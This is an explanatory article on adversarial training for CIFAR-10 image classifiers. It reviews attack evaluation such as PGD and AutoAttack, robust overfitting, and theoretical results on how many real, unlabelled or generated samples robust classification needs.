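# Whether more generated training images close the gap in robust accuracy

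## Adversarial training and the three gaps in robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class, though a person would hardly notice the change. The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from images that an attack has already altered. Classifiers trained this way still fail on a large share of attacked images, but they improve when trained on more images than the standard datasets contain. Since 2021 researchers have drawn these additional images from generative models, which learn from the original dataset and produce similar images. Adding millions of them raises accuracy under attack by several points, but each further million adds less. This pattern could result from a shortage of training examples, or from limits in the generator, the classifier or the attacks themselves.

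Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual attack may alter every pixel, but it may change each colour value by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, about 3%. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the change to the image and the l-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after the worst change within this limit. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right when the images are unaltered. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

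### Training against an attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with true label y drawn from the data distribution D, and ε for the perturbation limit. The loss L grows as the network puts less probability on the true label. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the change δ within the limit that raises the loss most. Training is the outer minimization, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

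Finding the exact maximum is computationally infeasible for a deep network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the limit. At each step, it calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, moves every value by a small fixed amount in that direction, and pulls back any value that is more than 8/255 from the original. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) took ten steps of 2/255 for each training image in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, a study of more than 150 adversarially trained networks. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so this kind of training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training on the same images.

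*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus a weight β times the largest disagreement an attack can produce between the network's predictions for the clean and attacked images. Raising β increases robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

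### Measuring robust accuracy

Testers can't check every change to an image within the limit, so they run an attack and measure the share of images the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. For years, many published figures were far too high because the attacks used were too weak.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced much of the unreliability of robustness tests to two features of PGD, the attack that most papers used. One is its fixed step size, which, if chosen badly, leaves the attack stuck at mediocre changes to the image. The other is its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the right class, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds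 it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. One classifier they tested had 89.48% accuracy against a gradient attack that used cross-entropy, but 0.00% when the attack used a loss unaffected by such rescaling.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, and an image counts as robust only if it survives them all:

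1. a version of PGD that uses cross-entropy and halves its own step size when progress stalls;
2. the same method with the rescaling-proof loss, aimed at particular wrong classes;
3. an attack called FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the decision;
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and proceeds by random search.

Croce and Hein retested 49 classifiers from recent papers, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than published. Thirteen fell by more than 10 percentage points and eight by more than 30. Errors of this size would be much larger than the effects at issue here. A network from Gowal and colleagues scored 71.08% against a 20-step PGD attack but 60.63% against their stronger set of attacks.

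Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made AutoAttack a common standard with *RobustBench*. They run it on the classifiers that others submit, and they exclude designs that tend to defeat attacks without being robust, such as classifiers with random components. AutoAttack also prints a warning when the gradient-free Square Attack succeeds noticeably where the gradient attacks failed, which is a sign that the gradients are misleading. The result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard scores 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% on attacked images made for a related network. The leaderboard therefore also lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each classifier. For plain adversarially trained networks, the two figures usually agree to within a tenth of a point, so comparisons between such networks are fairly safe.

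### Three gaps

The word "gap" has several meanings in this literature, and an intervention can close one gap while another stays open.

The extra-data gap is the difference in robust accuracy between classifiers trained with and without additional real images. The reference figures come from Gowal and colleagues, who in 2020 trained WRN-70-16, a wide residual network with 70 layers and about 267 million parameters. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, it reached 57.14% robust accuracy and 85.29% clean accuracy. With extra photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, it reached 65.87% robust accuracy and 91.10% clean accuracy, so the extra-data gap was 8.73 percentage points.

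The clean-robust gap is the difference between one classifier's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. For the same two networks, it was 28.15 points without the extra photographs and 25.23 with them. It narrowed by less than three points because the photographs also raised clean accuracy. Generated images have since closed the extra-data gap as it stood in 2020. By 2021 they had raised the same architecture to 66.10% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 88.74%, so the clean-robust gap was still more than 22 points. The current RobustBench leader, from 2024, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, a gap of almost 20 points.

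Zhang and colleagues define this gap exactly by splitting the robust error into the clean error and a "boundary error", the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within the perturbation limit of its decision boundary. The boundary error is the clean-robust gap. They also show, with a small example, that a classifier can have no gap and still be inaccurate. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the true label flips at intervals of ε, which is also the farthest an attack may move a point. If a classifier labels every point correctly, an attack can make it wrong at every point. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its gap is zero and its robust accuracy is higher. More examples would not help in this case, because the attacked point belongs to the other class.

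The clean-robust gap is different from the clean accuracy that a robust classifier loses relative to an ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones, found that recent robust models lose less clean accuracy than early ones, though the loss is still substantial on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the loss can be small. The top robust model on the leaderboard has clean accuracy about one point below that of the ordinary network listed there, though the ordinary network is much smaller.

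The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust accuracy on the training images and on the test images. Of the three gaps, it is the most directly tied to a shortage of examples, since a classifier that has memorized its training set will resist attacks on those images but not on others. However, a network too weak to resist attacks even on its training images will have a small gap despite poor robust accuracy on both sets.

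Memorization does occur in adversarial training. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely hurts test accuracy, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it lowers robust test accuracy in adversarial training. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 passes and again after 150. Robust test accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut. It had fallen to 48.6% by the end, although the network was still getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. Clean test accuracy rose slightly during the decline, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the problem. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on three other datasets.

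Early stopping was the most effective single remedy. The developer holds back some training images, measures robust accuracy on them during training and keeps the version of the network that scores highest. Penalties on large weights and two popular ways of distorting or blending the training images did no better. Wider networks were more robust both at their peak and at the end of training, but their robust accuracy still dropped between the two. Rice and colleagues clearly improved on early stopping alone only by combining it with 500,000 extra photographs, which raised a smaller network's robust accuracy from about 53% to 59.8%.

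Gowal and colleagues used early stopping, the simplest remedy for robust overfitting, for both of their reference networks. The extra-data gap of 8.73 points is therefore what extra photographs add on top of early stopping, and late-stage memorization alone cannot explain it.

### How a generator supplies images and labels

The generator in most of this work is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Its developers add random noise to real images, in amounts from faint to overwhelming, and train the network to estimate the clean image behind each noisy one. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it a little towards the network's latest estimate until no noise is left. Recent models need only about 20 steps. The new image also needs a label. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues,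 2023) used class conditioning, in which the diffusion model receives the class as an extra input, so an image made from the input "frog" is labelled "frog". *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) used a model that takes no class input and labelled its images with an ordinary classifier. Both methods can produce wrong labels, the first when the generated image doesn't resemble its class and the second when the classifier makes a mistake.

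For CIFAR-10, both groups trained their generators only on the original training images. The generated images therefore add no new photographs, unlike the extra images used to reach 65.87%.

The usual measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Inception, a fixed image-recognition network, converts real and generated images into lists of features, and FID is the distance between the two groups' feature means and covariances. Lower values are better. Wang and colleagues cite an FID of 1.97 for the newer diffusion model they adopted, EDM, and 3.17 for its predecessor, DDPM, although they could not tell the two models' images apart by eye. Because FID compares whole groups of images and ignores labels, a low value does not rule out mislabelled images or rare kinds of image that the generator never produces.

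### What could be holding robust accuracy down

There are at least five candidates:

- Too few samples: a robust classifier may need far more examples than an ordinary one, as a theoretical lower bound suggests for some data distributions, and then more images from a faithful generator should keep helping.
- An imperfect generator: its images differ from real ones as a group, and the robustness lost to that difference, the distribution-shift penalty, would remain however many images it produced.
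- Too small a model: Mądry and colleagues found that resisting strong attacks takes a significantly larger network than classifying clean images does, so a network may lack the capacity to use the images it gets.
- Too little computation: because every training step includes an attack, developers may stop before a large network has learned what millions of images could teach it.
- Attacked images that no longer fit their label: the perturbation limit is meant to leave the true class unchanged, but where a change within it makes people see a different class, a classifier that agrees with people will score an error.

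An experiment with real photographs shows how easily the three gaps can be confused. Gowal and colleagues ranked the images in 80 Million Tiny Images by how confidently an ordinary classifier placed them in a CIFAR-10 class, then trained the same small network, WRN-28-10, with the top 200,000, 500,000 or one million. Robust accuracy was 57.29%, 59.12% and 58.89%. They attributed the final drop to the less relevant images, but at 0.23 points it is no larger than the variation they saw between repeated runs of a similar set-up. It is safer to say that the second half-million images did not help. The reason is hard to identify because relevance fell as quantity rose. The network may have had all the samples it could use, or the lower-ranked images may have matched CIFAR-10 too poorly to be useful. Network size may also matter. In the same paper's final comparison, with extra photographs in both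 cases, WRN-28-10 reached 62.76%, about three points below the much larger WRN-70-16.

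## What theory says about the number of samples a robust classifier needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared how many training examples ordinary and robust classifiers need to reach a given accuracy, using artificial data simple enough for exact proofs. In their Gaussian model, a single example is enough to train an accurate ordinary classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the size of the image, whatever the training method. In their Bernoulli model, a single example is enough for both.

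### The Gaussian model

The Gaussian model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and an "image" x is a list of d numbers. The average image of the positive class is a vector θ and the average image of the negative class is −θ. (In this section θ stands for a class average, not for a network's weights.) Every number in an image also carries random noise with standard deviation σ:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

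The length of θ is √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The learner does not know θ. It estimates θ from n labelled examples by flipping the sign of the negative ones and taking the average:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier multiplies each number in a new image x by the matching entry of w, adds up the products and uses the sign of the sum, ⟨w, x⟩, as the label.

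An attack may change each number by at most ε. Against a positive image, the best attack lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change takes ε times the size of that weight off the score, so together they take off ε times the l1 norm of w, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The robust margin is what remains:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\langle w, x+\delta\rangle \;=\; y\langle w, x\rangle - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

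The classifier resists the attack if this margin is positive. The first term, the signal, averages about d regardless of the number of examples n. The penalty ε‖w‖₁ depends on n because each weight is the true entry of θ plus an error of about σ/√n. On an unaltered image, these errors mostly cancel because some raise the score and others lower it, but an attacker can make them all push the score in the same direction. When the errors dominate the weights, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n, so the penalty is about 0.8εσd/√n. The signal exceeds the penalty only if n is greater than about 0.64ε²σ².

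With one very noisy example, the score on an unaltered image averages d and has a standard deviation of about σ²√d. One example is therefore enough for ordinary classification as long as σ² is small compared with √d. At the highest noise level at which one example is enough, σ² is proportional to √d, so the number of examples needed for robustness grows like ε²√d.

Schmidt and colleagues proved three theorems of this kind. The constants c, c₁ and c₂ do not depend on d, and their values differ between theorems.

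- Theorem 4: if ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ ≤ c·d^(1/4), a classifier trained on one example has, with high probability, an ordinary error of at most 1%.
- Theorem 5: if ‖θ‖₂ = √d and σ ≤ c₁·d^(1/4), the averaged classifier has, with high probability, a robust error of at most 1% once n ≥ c₂ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller ε, one example is enough.
- Theorem 6: if the entries of θ come from a standard normal distribution, σ = c₁·d^(1/4) and n ≤ c₂ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d).

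Below the threshold in Theorem 6, the examples are almost no help for robustness, because a classifier can reach an error of ½ by giving every image the same label. The theorem also covers non-linear classifiers and algorithms with unlimited computing power.

The proof of Theorem 6 depends on how much information n examples give about θ. The best estimate of θ is their average, shrunk towards zero by the factor n/(σ² + n). Given only the examples, a new positive image is this estimate plus noise, and a new negative image is minus the estimate plus the same kind of noise. If no entry of the estimate is larger than ε, an attacker can subtract the whole estimate from positive images and add it to negative ones. This makes the two classes indistinguishable, so any classifier is wrong half the time. Ruling out this attack takes on the order of ε²σ²/log d examples, enough for the largest entry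 of the estimate to exceed ε. The attack makes the same change to every image of a class, whatever the classifier.

The numbers of examples in Theorems 5 and 6 grow at the same rate apart from a factor of log d. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) extends the result to a more general family of Gaussian models.

### A worked example

Let d be 3,072, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 3 and ε = 0.5.

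After training on one example, the classifier gives unaltered images an average score of 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 526. The average is almost six standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the classifier makes far fewer than one error in a million images. But its weights have an average absolute value of 2.53, while the true entries have size 1. The attack therefore lowers the score by 0.5 × 2.53 × 3,072, or about 3,880. The average falls to about −810, roughly 1.5 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, and the robust error is about 94%, which is worse than giving every image the same label.

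More examples shrink the errors in the weights, as these figures for a typical set of training examples show:

| Training examples | Average absolute weight | Signal minus penalty, per number | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 | −0.26 | 94% |
| 2 | 1.88 | 0.06 | 31% |
| 3 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 3% |
| 4 | 1.45 | 0.27 | 0.3% |
| 9 | 1.17 | 0.42 | under 0.001% |

The rough threshold 0.64ε²σ² is 1.44 here, and the margin does turn positive between one example and two.

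The theorems cannot supply such figures for real data, because they give a rate of growth with very loose constants. In the appendix, Schmidt and colleagues give the lower bound with explicit constants as ε²σ²/(8 log d). For this example, the bound is about 0.035 of a training example, so it rules out nothing. The explicit version of Theorem 5 doesn't cover this example, since it requires σ to be at most d^(1/4)/32, or 0.23, and ε to be at most 0.25. With σ at that limit and d at 3,072, the number of training examples that guarantees robustness is about four million times the lower bound.

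Even better constants would not give the number of samples needed for CIFAR-10, because its photographs are not drawn from two Gaussian distributions and nobody knows what value of σ would correspond to them. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the noise in real images may be much smaller than in their model, which would make robust classification easier. Their lower bound also assumes that θ could point in almost any direction. An algorithm with built-in assumptions about images, such as an ordinary image classifier with convolutional layers, might need fewer examples.

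### How the need depends on the data

In the Bernoulli model, every number in an image is +1 or −1. Each number matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ and is flipped otherwise, so a small τ makes the classes hard to tell apart. Schmidt and colleagues chose the model because it resembles MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one training example is again enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%.

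When ε is comparable to τ, linear classifiers again need on the order of √d examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor. When ε is above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one in six, however many examples it is trained on. A simple non-linear step avoids this problem by replacing every non-negative number in the image with +1 and every negative number with −1 before classification. As long as ε is below 1, an attack can't push a number across zero, so this thresholding restores the original image exactly. One training example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

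The two models are equally easy for an ordinary classifier but differ greatly in difficulty for a robust one. The number of extra samples that robustness needs therefore depends on the dataset and, in the Bernoulli model, on the type of classifier. It also depends on the strength of the guarantee. For some families of classifiers, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that resisting all but a small fraction of the allowed changes can take no more samples than ordinary learning.

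Two results from 2026 concern guarantees that hold for every possible data distribution, given a fixed family of classifiers, and at first seem to contradict Schmidt and colleagues. The standard measure of how rich a family is, its VC dimension, is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible combination. For linear classifiers it is roughly d. If some member of the family makes no errors, ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by α to guarantee an error of at most α. The best earlier guarantee for robust learning required a number exponential in the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to a linear number. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently reached the same bound and also matched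 the ordinary rate, up to a constant factor, when every member of the family makes some errors. These results hold whatever changes the attacker may make, so by this standard robustness requires no additional samples.

The results are compatible because they concern different distributions. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest one for ordinary learning, where a linear classifier needs about d examples even without robustness. The Gaussian model is a single distribution on which ordinary learning needs only one example and robust learning needs about √d, which is far more than one but far less than d. CIFAR-10 is also a single distribution, and ordinary networks learn it well from 50,000 images, so the comparison by Schmidt and colleagues is more relevant to it.

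Some of the robust error that looks like a shortage of samples could instead come from relying on one classifier. Both methods behind the 2026 bounds train many robust classifiers on random selections of the examples and let them vote, so an attacker has to find one change that fools half of them at once. A single adversarially trained classifier has no such guarantee. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some families of classifiers with a VC dimension of only 1, any method that must return a single member of the family can fail no matter how many examples it gets. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting would help real networks, and Montasser proved that voting can require a number of classifiers exponential in the VC dimension.

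### Smaller training sets in practice

Schmidt and colleagues also tested their prediction on three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They trained networks on random subsets of increasing size, each containing the one before, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. For every subset and attack strength, they kept the best result across network sizes and training settings because they wanted to study the data rather than one network.

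On all three datasets, classifiers needed significantly more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach the same accuracy without one. SVHN is the most informative case because it is large enough for the accuracy curves to flatten, and clean accuracy there levelled off well before robust accuracy.

Results on MNIST matched the Bernoulli model's prediction. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, the network needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours are far from binary.

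The clearest sign of a shortage of training images came from the full CIFAR-10 training set. A wide residual network resisted attacks on practically all its training images but had only 47% robust accuracy on the test images, a robust generalization gap of about 50 points. Its clean accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was around 90%, close to robust training accuracy.

These experiments only partly support the theory. Robust classification may have a lower maximum accuracy than ordinary classification even with unlimited data, which would also make it need more images to reach any given accuracy. The CIFAR-10 curves end at 50,000 images, before any of them levels off. Robust overfitting probably also accounts for some of the 50-point gap.

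### Models in which more data hurts

More samples do not help in every model. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied adversarial training on Gaussian data similar to that of Schmidt and colleagues, but with weights of limited size and a loss proportional to the score. They measured the loss on unaltered test data, so their results concern clean performance and not robust accuracy. Its course depends on how ε compares with μ, the size of the entries in the class averages:

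- When ε is well below μ, every additional example lowers the loss.
- When ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. The rising stretch becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.
- When ε is at least μ, the loss rises with every additional example beyond some number.

A simple case, in which an image is a single number and the class averages are +1 and −1, shows why. Adversarial training in effect shifts every training example by ε towards the other class. If ε is greater than 1, the shifted averages change places, and the rule that fits them best labels unaltered images backwards. With few examples, noise often hides this and the classifier learns the right rule by luck, but with many it reliably learns the wrong one. If ε is slightly below 1, the shifted averages stay barely on their own sides of zero. The classifier then often learns the wrong rule from a moderate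 number of examples and needs a large number to learn the right one reliably.

An attack with ε above μ can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other, so the label no longer fits the attacked image. More data can hurt even when ε is below μ. In simulations with a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, Min and colleagues found that more data raised the loss at ε = 0.7, with class averages of 1.

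*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), a companion paper from the same group, proves that for Gaussian and Bernoulli data, more training examples can widen the difference between a robust and an ordinary classifier's loss on unaltered data. This is a weaker finding, because the difference can widen even when both classifiers improve, if the ordinary one improves faster.

More data does not seem to hurt on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255. The extra photographs that Gowal and colleagues used raised both clean and robust accuracy. Both figures are averages over all the test images, though, and attacks within the limit could still move some images across a class boundary.

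### Unlabelled samples can fill the shortfall

Even where robustness does require more samples, they need not all have labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, returned to the Gaussian model and rescaled its noise so that ordinary classification takes n₀ labelled examples instead of one. With that many, the averaged classifier has an ordinary error of at most one third. With 4ε²√(d/n₀) times as many labelled examples, its robust error is at most 0.1%. They then replaced most of the labelled examples with unlabelled ones, using a procedure called self-training:

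1. Train an intermediate classifier on the n₀ labelled examples by averaging, as before.
2. Use it to assign a label, known as a pseudo-label, to every unlabelled example.
3. Train the final classifier by averaging the unlabelled examples with their pseudo-labels.

Their theorem applies when ε²√(d/n₀) exceeds a certain constant, which is also when robust accuracy requires many more examples than ordinary accuracy. It guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% from n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(d/n₀) times as many unlabelled ones. If ε²√(d/n₀) were 100, the learner could use either 400n₀ labelled examples or n₀ labelled and 28,800n₀ unlabelled ones. The second option uses 72 times as many images in total, but this factor does not change as d grows, and the number of labelled examples stays at n₀.

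Self-training works even though the intermediate classifier may mislabel a third of the examples. In the final average, each correct pseudo-label adds a copy of θ and each wrong one subtracts a copy. Because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, a positive multiple of θ remains, and with high probability that multiple is at least one sixth. The random noise shrinks towards zero as the number of examples grows. Only the direction of the weights matters, because doubling them all doubles both the signal and the attacker's penalty, so the final classifier approaches the ideal one.

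In this model, the labelled examples only have to make the classifier roughly right, and the additional images it needs for robustness don't have to be labelled. Two other papers reached similar conclusions at about the same time. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) proves that, in the same Gaussian model, the number of unlabelled examples required matches the number of labelled examples required, up to constant factors. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) concludes that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in a Gaussian mixture can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. Carmon and colleagues also measured gains of several points on CIFAR-10 from unlabelled photographs.

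These results assume that the unlabelled images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues analysed the case where only a fraction α of them do and the rest are pure noise, which also receives pseudo-labels. The learner can still become robust, but it needs 1/α times as many relevant images as it would without the noise. If half the images are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant images and four times as many in total. Adding irrelevant images to a collection that was just large enough can therefore make it insufficient. A milder form of this effect may explain why Gowal and colleagues gained nothing from their second half-million web photographs.

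## What theory says about samples drawn from a generative model

Carmon and colleagues assume that extra images come from the real distribution, but images from a generator do not. The output of a CIFAR-10 generator depends only on the 50,000 training images, random numbers and the assumptions built into its design. The classifier already has those training images, so it is not obvious why generated ones should help it.

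### The data-processing argument

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the puzzle precise. Let W be the unknown distribution of real photographs, X the training images and Y the images that a generator makes from X. Then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Random noise inside the generator does not help, because the noise is unrelated to W. Training on the originals and the generated images together does not help either, since X and Y jointly reveal exactly as much about W as X does alone. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the inequality seems to leave synthetic data with no value beyond the model and the data behind them.

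The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every learning algorithm, including one that fits a generator to n real examples, draws a million images from it, and trains a classifier on all of them. The bound therefore depends on the number of real examples, however many images the generator adds. In their Gaussian model, a generator might estimate the class averages as w and −w and draw new images around them. A classifier that averages a million of these images recovers w, which it could have computed from the real examples, so its robust error stays the same.

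Gains are still possible for real networks, partly because the inequality applies to the information in the training images, not to how much of it a given training method extracts. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) illustrate this difference with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any fact about the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader with limited computation learns a great deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted version. Xu and colleagues define usable information as the amount by which seeing the data lowers the expected loss of the best predictor in a restricted set. Decryption can increase usable information, even though it cannot increase mutual information.

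Robust overfitting suggests that adversarial training uses its training images poorly. A generator might turn the content of those images into samples that are harder to memorize.

Computation does not always produce something learnable, though. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of cellular automata, rows of cells that change by a fixed rule. The rules they compared used equal computation and had very similar programs, but the models learned the output of one almost at once, could not predict the output of another at all, and slowly kept learning patterns in the output of a third. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether a particular generator helps a particular classifier.

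Gains can also come from the generator's design. The limit applies to all the inputs together, including background knowledge, as *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes explicit. Diffusion models for images usually contain convolutional layers, which build in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the picture. If these assumptions fit photographs, the generated images pass them on to the classifier. Most image classifiers have convolutional layers too, but they are trained only to separate the classes, so they may not benefit from the assumptions in the same way.

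Gowal and colleagues tested a generator simple enough to inspect completely. For each CIFAR-10 class, they reduced the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers each, computed the mean and covariance of those numbers, and drew 100,000 new images from the matching normal distribution. These images are coloured blurs with an FID of about 118. Training on batches of 80% original images and 20% blurs raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%. Ten networks trained without the blurs varied by about 0.39 points, so the gain is small but probably real. The blurs contain no information about photographs that isn't already in the training images.

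### Three parts of robustness

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, analysed what happens when a classifier trains on one distribution and faces attacks on another. They measure robustness as the average distance from an image to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{h(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

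Here h is the classifier, D the distribution of real images and d a measure of distance, such as the l-infinity norm. An image that h misclassifies without any attack counts as zero. Let D̃ be the generator's distribution and S a training set of n images drawn from it. Robustness on real images then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)}_{\text{training robustness}} - \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)\big]}_{\text{generalization penalty}} - \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big]}_{\text{distribution-shift penalty}}$$

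The generalization penalty is the drop in robustness from the generated training images to new images from the same generator. The distribution-shift penalty is the further drop from those new images to real ones.

Theorem 1 of Sehwag and colleagues bounds the distribution-shift penalty by the conditional Wasserstein distance. To compute this distance, one matches the real images of each class with generated images of the same class, chooses the matching with the smallest average distance between partners, and averages the result over the classes. If both distributions contain the classes in the same proportions, then for every classifier

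$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \le \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality:

1. Take a real image x and its generated partner x″, which have the same label y.
2. Let x′ be the image nearest to x″ that the classifier does not label y. Because x has the same label, x′ is also an error for x.
3. The distance from x to its nearest error is therefore at most the distance from x to x″ plus the distance from x″ to x′.
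4. Averaged over all pairs, this gives Rob(h, D) ≤ cwd(D, D̃) + Rob(h, D̃). Exchanging the two distributions gives the other half of the theorem.

For a network of fixed size, the generalization penalty shrinks towards zero as n grows, because the training set more closely matches the generator's distribution. The bound on the distribution-shift penalty does not depend on n, so that penalty can remain unchanged even with unlimited generated images. Training robustness may even fall as n grows, because the same network has more images to fit. A small network or a short training run would affect robust accuracy through training robustness.

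Theorem 1 gives an upper bound on the distribution-shift penalty, and the actual penalty may be much smaller. Sehwag and colleagues prove that no tighter bound holds for every classifier and every pair of distributions. Their proof takes a given classifier and moves each real image part of the way towards its nearest error, which produces a distribution where the penalty exactly equals the conditional Wasserstein distance. There is no reason to expect a diffusion model to shift images this way. They leave open whether some training method always does much better than the bound.

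The ceiling is also hard to apply to CIFAR-10 because the conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to compute from samples of images. Sehwag and colleagues therefore checked the theorem on ten artificial Gaussian classes, where an upper bound on the distance has an exact formula, and the difference in robustness stayed below that bound. Average distance to the nearest error also does not determine robust accuracy. If half the images have their nearest error at 0 and half at 20/255, the average is 10/255 and robust accuracy at 8/255 is 50%. If every image has its nearest error at 10/255, the average is the same but robust accuracy at 8/255 is 100%.

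If a fraction p of the training distribution is real, the bound falls only in proportion, to (1 − p) times the conditional Wasserstein distance. With 50,000 real and 50 million generated images, each used equally often, p is about 0.1%. Showing the real images more often raises p, but the theorem assumes that they are fresh draws from the real distribution. Repeating the same 50,000 images brings back the generalization penalty that the generated images were meant to remove.

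### When generated images are good enough

Gowal and colleagues asked when training on generated images would give a classifier as robust as training on the real distribution. An appendix to *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) contains an earlier version of their answer. They consider a set of realistic images, each with a true label, and an ordinary classifier that labels the generator's output. They then state four conditions:

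- Accurate labels: the labelling classifier is right on every realistic image.
- Matching distribution: the generator produces every kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.
- No adversarial samples: the generator never produces an image that lies within the perturbation limit of a realistic one but gets a different label from the labelling classifier.
- Coverage: every region of the realistic set has some chance, however small, of appearing in the generator's output.

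Proposition 1 concerns classifiers of limited capacity. For these, accurate labels and a matching distribution are enough, because training on generated images then minimizes the same quantity as training on real ones. Proposition 2 concerns classifiers of unlimited capacity and replaces the matching distribution with two much weaker requirements, coverage and the absence of adversarial samples.

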